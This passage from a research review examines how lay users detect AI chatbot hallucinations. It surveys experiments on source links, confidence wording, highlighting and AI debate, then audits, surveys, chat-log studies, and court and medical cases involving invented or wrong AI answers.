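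Most participants (189 of 308) opened none of the links they saw. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5% for those who had no sources. People who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even among those who opened a source, 63% still followed the wrong answer.

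The researchers had attached these sources themselves, after confirming that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links in real AI research reports often do not support the claims next to them, so they would probably help less. They could also do harm, because some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign that an answer was credible.

People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, and simple division shows that Brazil's share is roughly half, not two thirds. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

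Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT, then asked them to try again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the first answer. Participants changed their answer in only three of 47 attempts, but they became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, although a model can repeat some wrong answers as easily as right ones.

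### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A chatbot could instead tell users how likely each answer is to be right, since its ordinary prose conveys little of this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people, who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was correct. The models' own answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of participants, who saw only the text.

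Participants trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better than the rest.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write each answer in three versions, worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". People rated an answer as more likely to be right when its wording was more confident. To simulate a system whose wording matches the model's own confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ratings were real, but no participant used a system that chose its wording this way.

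Asking a model to sound unsure can also introduce new errors. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to express doubt about this answer, it said the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A lay user might take that as a valid reason to reject a correct answer.

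Better estimates did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants mostly kept the model's choice, and when they replaced it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. They also could not ask an adviser, as a tenant who doubts an answer can.

Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as informative as the confidence itself. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC of confidence signals mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. A user who rejected every answer marked "not sure" would face a similar loss.

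The choice of phrase matters too. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and others from the team behind the Theta experiment tested expressions of doubt on 404 people answering medical questions. "I'm not sure, but..." made participants agree with the system less often and get more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The researchers chose which answers sounded doubtful, so the experiment did not test a real confidence signal.

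Showing people a verdict can also lead them to accept it instead of judging for themselves. In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave human fact-checkers an AI assistant that checked claims. The fact-checkers relied on it too much when it displayed its label, confidence and explanation, and more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. They were already looking for errors, unlike most chatbot users.

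### Highlighted words and implied answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw words highlighted in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. A fourth group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

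The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.55 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.64 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.57 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.61 |

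Highlighting made people follow wrong advice much less often, but they also followed less of the right advice, so most of the change was lower trust. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, which is surprising because the disclaimer was identical on every answer. This improvement may be due to chance, since it was only just significant ($p = 0.04$) and none of the three remedies reliably improved the ratio on the bean jars.

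In one experiment, advice worked badly when it only implied the answer. People who were given the answer outright moved more than halfway toward it 80% of the time when it was better than their own guess and 61% of the time when it wasn't. When people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, both figures fell to 45%. Some may have decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort.

The highlights reflected real word probabilities, so they were closer to a detector than most of the cues in these experiments. But a low probability can mean that the model had several good ways to phrase a sentence. Bo and colleagues also manipulated which answer the advice recommended, so the probabilities may have had little to do with whether that answer was right. The participants were also not lay users in the usual sense, because the researchers wanted tasks that anybody could reason about and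 left out questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

Highlighting worked much better in the second SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which ordinary shoppers compared cars. The colors marked the cargo figures to which the model had given a low probability. People who saw the colors spotted wrong figures far more often and chose the right car more often. The most likely reason is that shoppers who see a colored number know exactly what to look up, while readers who see a colored word in the middle of a logical argument have nothing definite to check.

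*HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that adds several such cues to ChatGPT, and is an example of design work that has advanced further than testing. The researchers first had nine people try mock-ups with preset confidence scores, source links, underlined passages and notices about commercial interests. Some liked the colored score because they could understand it without reading much, but they could only guess what it was based on. The researchers then built a working version, surveyed 17 people about its design and interviewed five users. They conclude that the prototype makes users more cautious, but the study was too small to establish whether users also rejected correct answers more often.

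### Descriptions of where a system fails

A notice could also tell users which kinds of answers are likely to be wrong. For example, the maker of a chatbot might warn that it is reliable on national housing law but often wrong about local rules. A tenant needs no legal knowledge to see that a question about a city ordinance is about local rules.

In 2023, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong had 225 non-specialists work with AI systems that detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some participants also read short descriptions of the kinds of cases the system handled well or badly. The descriptions helped people notice the system's mistakes and rely on it more where it was more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues consider such targeted information more promising than general warnings, though they stress that the evidence is limited.

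This evidence also comes from an easier situation, because participants could look at the bird or read the review and form their own opinion, whereas a tenant has nothing comparable to look at. The researchers also supplied the descriptions. To write accurate ones, a company would have to test its chatbot on many questions with known answers, and it would have to update them whenever the model changed.

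General training in using AI does not reliably protect users from its errors. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem in their own field on which GPT-4 tended to mislead them. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. The training covered how to write prompts rather than where the model fails.

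### Critiques and debates

A second model can also give the user reasons to doubt an answer. It can write a critique that lists what is wrong with the answer, or two models can debate, arguing for opposite answers before a person who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If they are right, the person judging the debate could reach a correct answer that they could not have found alone.

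Most of the evidence on critiques comes from people who know the subject. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Programmers working with it made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone. A lay user could not filter out the false reports, and might reject good code because of them.

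Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known test of debate with human judges in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*:

1. The researchers took a question about a long story and two possible answers, one of them right.
2. Two AI debaters, which had the full text of the story, each argued for one of the answers.
3. The debaters responded to each other over several rounds and could quote the story. Software marked the quotations that really appeared in it.
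4. A person who could not see the story chose an answer.

After a debate, the judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers put the judges in the position of lay users by withholding the text they needed to check the answers. Part of the gain must come from the quotations, since the judges could have learned something about the story from them even without a debate.

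In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between a debate and a single adviser who might argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They used human debaters and the same kind of story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one adviser. This also helps to explain why readers did so badly in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where nobody argued against the model.

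Showing people arguments for both sides has not always made them more accurate. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for two competing answers to hard reading comprehension questions. The arguments did not improve accuracy, and adding a round of rebuttals didn't help either. In a study published in 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People relied less on wrong explanations as a result, but they were not reliably more accurate than people who used a search engine. The study had only 80 participants, divided among five conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

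People's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps them. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debates about disputed claims on COVID-19 and climate change, where judges often start with firm opinions. Debate improved judges' accuracy by 4% to 10% over a single AI adviser, depending on the topic. On COVID-19, the gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views but only about 5% for skeptics.

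The judges in the story experiments always had a right answer to choose from and could trust the marked quotations. A tenant may have neither advantage when two chatbots debate whether a landlord may keep a deposit, each quoting housing law. If both chatbots have learned the same outdated notice period, neither will argue for the correct one. If nothing checks their quotations, the tenant may choose the side whose invented statute is more convincing.

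## Audits, surveys and recorded cases from everyday use

Researchers who run an experiment know which answers are wrong, but in everyday use an error becomes known only if somebody recognizes it. That person may be an auditor who knows the subject or a doctor treating someone who followed the AI's advice.

### Audits by people who know the answers

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI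 Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven tools answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong or out of date about 7% of the time on average. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The researchers could check the answer against the dates that election offices publish. A voter could do the same, but a plausible date would give them no reason to.

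Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. A Claude model has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, so a voter who chose a chatbot by that score could have picked the least reliable one on this subject.

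The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

That figure is not an error rate, though it is often taken for one. The article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* makes this mistake in its title, but its text reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% is the closest to a hallucination rate, since an answer can be true and still cite the wrong article. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of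 poor sourcing.

The BBC had published a similar study in February 2025. The EBU reports that, among answers judged only by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. All four companies have since released newer models, so the current figure may be much lower. The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome, because the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. But unlike most people who ask a chatbot for the news, they knew the stories.

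Researchers choose the questions in audits of this kind, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 answers from conversations that people had started themselves. Only 12 contained factual claims, because most of the questions were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Nine of the 12 had at least one error, typically a number that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, a user choosing between several answers picked the one with the most mistakes.

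One user in that collection, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught it making something up. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Both users doubted answers based on what they already believed, which was a good guide only for the comics expert. The study includes only 12 factual answers, too few to estimate an error rate.

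### What people say about checking

Surveys give very different figures for how many people check AI answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% selectively and 11% never.

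People who checked selectively mostly decided by what was at stake, looking things up for a university essay but not for an everyday question. Some waited until an answer seemed odd, which works only if they know enough to notice a wrong answer. One participant described a better rule, which was to check more when an error would matter more and when they were less able to judge the answer.

Ryser and colleagues attribute most unchecked answers to users' lack of expertise and knowledge of the subject. The evidence is thin, because only 3% of participants explained why they did not check. The two explanations quoted are that ChatGPT seemed "reputable" and that its information presumably came from valid Google sources. Both are mistaken beliefs about ChatGPT that someone who knew the subject well could also hold.

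The 38% is probably too high. Some participants said they always verified and then described relying on summaries without question. Others seem to have learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. The participants came through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so they may also have been more careful than most users. Ryser and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025 that found less checking. In one by the consulting firm EY, 27% of users in Germany said they verified AI content. In the other, a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

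Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research published a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions of using AI at work. The workers said they had thought critically on about 59% of these occasions. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. Some also said they found it hard to inspect answers in fields they did not know. These are correlations between self-reports, and confident workers are not always competent. But the pattern fits the lay user's problem, since people who felt less able to do a task also reported scrutinizing the AI's work less.

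Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper in which service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Checking is more common where it is easy and expected. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 211 students reported that they usually verified AI output, often in several ways. Their course taught them to do this, and on many assignments they could just run the code.

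### What conversation logs show

Chat logs record what users do, rather than what they later say they did. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two public collections of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots. They used a language model to find 368,644 user replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation, and to sort the replies into three groups: those that asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), those that disputed the answer, and those that carried on without doing either. The first two groups made up 28.7% of the replies.

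Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used software to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8%.

| Source | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | Users who say they always verify | 38% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Users who say they verify selectively | 51% |
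| EY survey, Germany | Users who say they verify | 27% |
| Biswas and Lin | Replies that ask for support or dispute a checkable answer | 28.7% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which the user questions the reasoning | 15.8% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which the user checks facts | 8.7% |

People may report more checking in surveys than logs show without necessarily exaggerating, because logs miss checks made outside the chat. If a tenant reads a chatbot's answer and then verifies it on the housing ministry's website, the log doesn't record the check. Logs can also make people look more careful than they are. Biswas and Lin's data count asking "are you sure?" as checking, even though the user is asking the same model that made the claim.

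Chatbots also gave users little to check. In the same data, 31.9% of answers appealed to some authority, such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The real gap is still large but smaller than this, because about a third of the passages the software picked out were not real appeals to authority, and the collections may have lost some links that users originally saw.

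Much of the doubting occurred in a minority of conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. In Anthropic's data, users checked facts in 9.2% of ordinary conversations but in only 5.5% of those in which Claude produced something like a document or an app. Anthropic suggests that users may check less because polished work looks finished, but also that they may test an app elsewhere.

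None of this shows whether people doubt the right answers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) comes closer, because a language model judged whether the chatbot's position in each exchange was correct:

| What the chatbot did | Users pushed back when it was right | Users pushed back when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

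People pushed back mainly when the chatbot disagreed with them, and whether it was right made less difference. Treating pushback as a flag gives an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.53 in both rows, barely better than guessing. Users did slightly better when a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged who was right in 150 of the disagreements. By its judgments, they objected to 27% of wrong positions and 14% of right ones. Some users presumably doubted an answer and didn't say so. But a tenant probably won't challenge a chatbot that wrongly agrees with them about their deposit.

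### Invented cases in court

Court decisions provide the best public record of hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions in mid-May 2026. By November 23 it listed 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

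Most of the people involved had no lawyer. The legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in October, 885 concerning people representing themselves and 587 concerning lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list of confirmed and suspected incidents in Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), in which 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers.

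The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers were suing an airline, and their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. They used ChatGPT and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. One of the two lawyers who filed the brief had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer yes. When the court asked for copies, the two lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

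Lawyers who cite invented cases could usually have caught the error by looking up the citation, a routine part of their job, but they weren't skeptical enough to check. In November 2026, British newspapers reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes its report. People who see such an answer above their search results may not think of themselves as having asked a chatbot.

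An invented case is unusually likely to be discovered in court, because the other side pays a lawyer to look for weaknesses and the judge may also look up the authorities. But the discovery comes after the filing, and a litigant without a lawyer may not find out until the judge rejects the argument. In a 2023 Australian appeal, the court found that an unrepresented man had cited fictitious authorities, and dismissed the appeal.

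### A refund and a poisoning

Outside court filings, nobody has the job of looking for errors, and they often surface through their consequences. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that travelers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow this. Its staff knew the policy, so they recognized the error, but by then Moffatt had paid. A screenshot of the conversation made it possible to prove what the chatbot had written. (The conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.)

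In a medical case that Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues published in 2025, the error came to light because the user became ill. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He came to a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and then developed hallucinations. His doctors suspected bromide after seeing odd blood test results and consulting a poison control center. The bromide level in his blood was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range.

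The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide and added that the context mattered, but it did not give a health warning or ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have read a statement that was true in a different context. A chemist would have known that it didn't apply to food. The man had studied nutrition in college, which apparently gave him the idea but didn't lead him to doubt the answer.

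### Why case counts are not error rates

An error gets into a record only after several things have happened. If $E$ is the number of errors, the expected number of recorded cases is

$$R = E \cdot s \cdot r \cdot w$$

Here $s$ is the chance that somebody able to recognize the error sees it, $r$ is the chance that this person does recognize it, and $w$ is the chance that the error then reaches a public record. The following numbers are invented, but they show how misleading a count can be:

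| | False citations in court filings | False answers to private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Somebody able to recognize the error sees it | 90% | 1% |
| That person recognizes it | 60% | 60% |
| The error reaches a public record | 50% | 0.1% |
| Recorded cases | 270 | 0.6 |

In this example, private errors are 100 times as common as errors in court, but the record contains 450 times as many errors from court. A tenant who wrongly believes that the landlord may keep the deposit never asks for it, so the error goes unrecorded. Errors in answers to lay users are especially likely to be missing from the record, because usually no one else sees the answer.

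Counts also can't show which groups make more mistakes. Other experts read what lawyers and scientists publish, so their errors are much more likely to be discovered. Fortune (2026) nevertheless cites Charlotin's database and a study of invented references in biomedical research as evidence that experts are no less likely to be fooled than anyone else. In *MEDHALU*, where experts and laypeople judged the same answers, the experts did better. Lee warns that his own percentages do not establish who errs more often, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits.

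Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. After rising for years, Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models. Some of the drop is probably due to the delay between a court's decision and the case's appearance in the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, courts had decided about 1,600 of the cases by mid-May, when the database listed only 1,455. The counts for the latest quarters will therefore probably grow.

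The errors may also have become harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Unlike an invented case, a false quotation from a real case is discovered only if somebody looks for it in the decision. If the share of errors that lawyers and judges recognize had dropped from 60% to 49%, the count would have fallen from 462 to about 376 with no change in the number of errors.

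Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found. More recently he told Robert that there weren't that many, all things considered. Both may be true, since courts handle millions of filings a year.

### Who has the duty to verify

Courts have held the person who signs a filing responsible for checking it, whatever tool produced it. In *Mata*, Judge Castel faulted the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the cases they cited after the other side had questioned them. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes that at least one US state now requires filings to verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate.

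Judges have become less willing to accept excuses for AI errors. In a case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. Lawyers who buy specialist products are not excused either. A federal appeals court wrote in April 2026 that the risk remains even when trusted legal technology companies supply the tools.

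*Moffatt* supports the same conclusion for companies. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it places the duty on the airline, which knew the right answer.

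People who represent themselves in court are lay users in much the same position as Moffatt, but they get less protection because the court treats what they file as their own. In June 2023, in one of the earliest US cases in Charlotin's database, a court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer and ordered them to pay the other side's legal costs.

Users can at least check whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and even lawyers skip it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations from real decisions. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200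 employees. After learning that the quotations were false, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the law in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.
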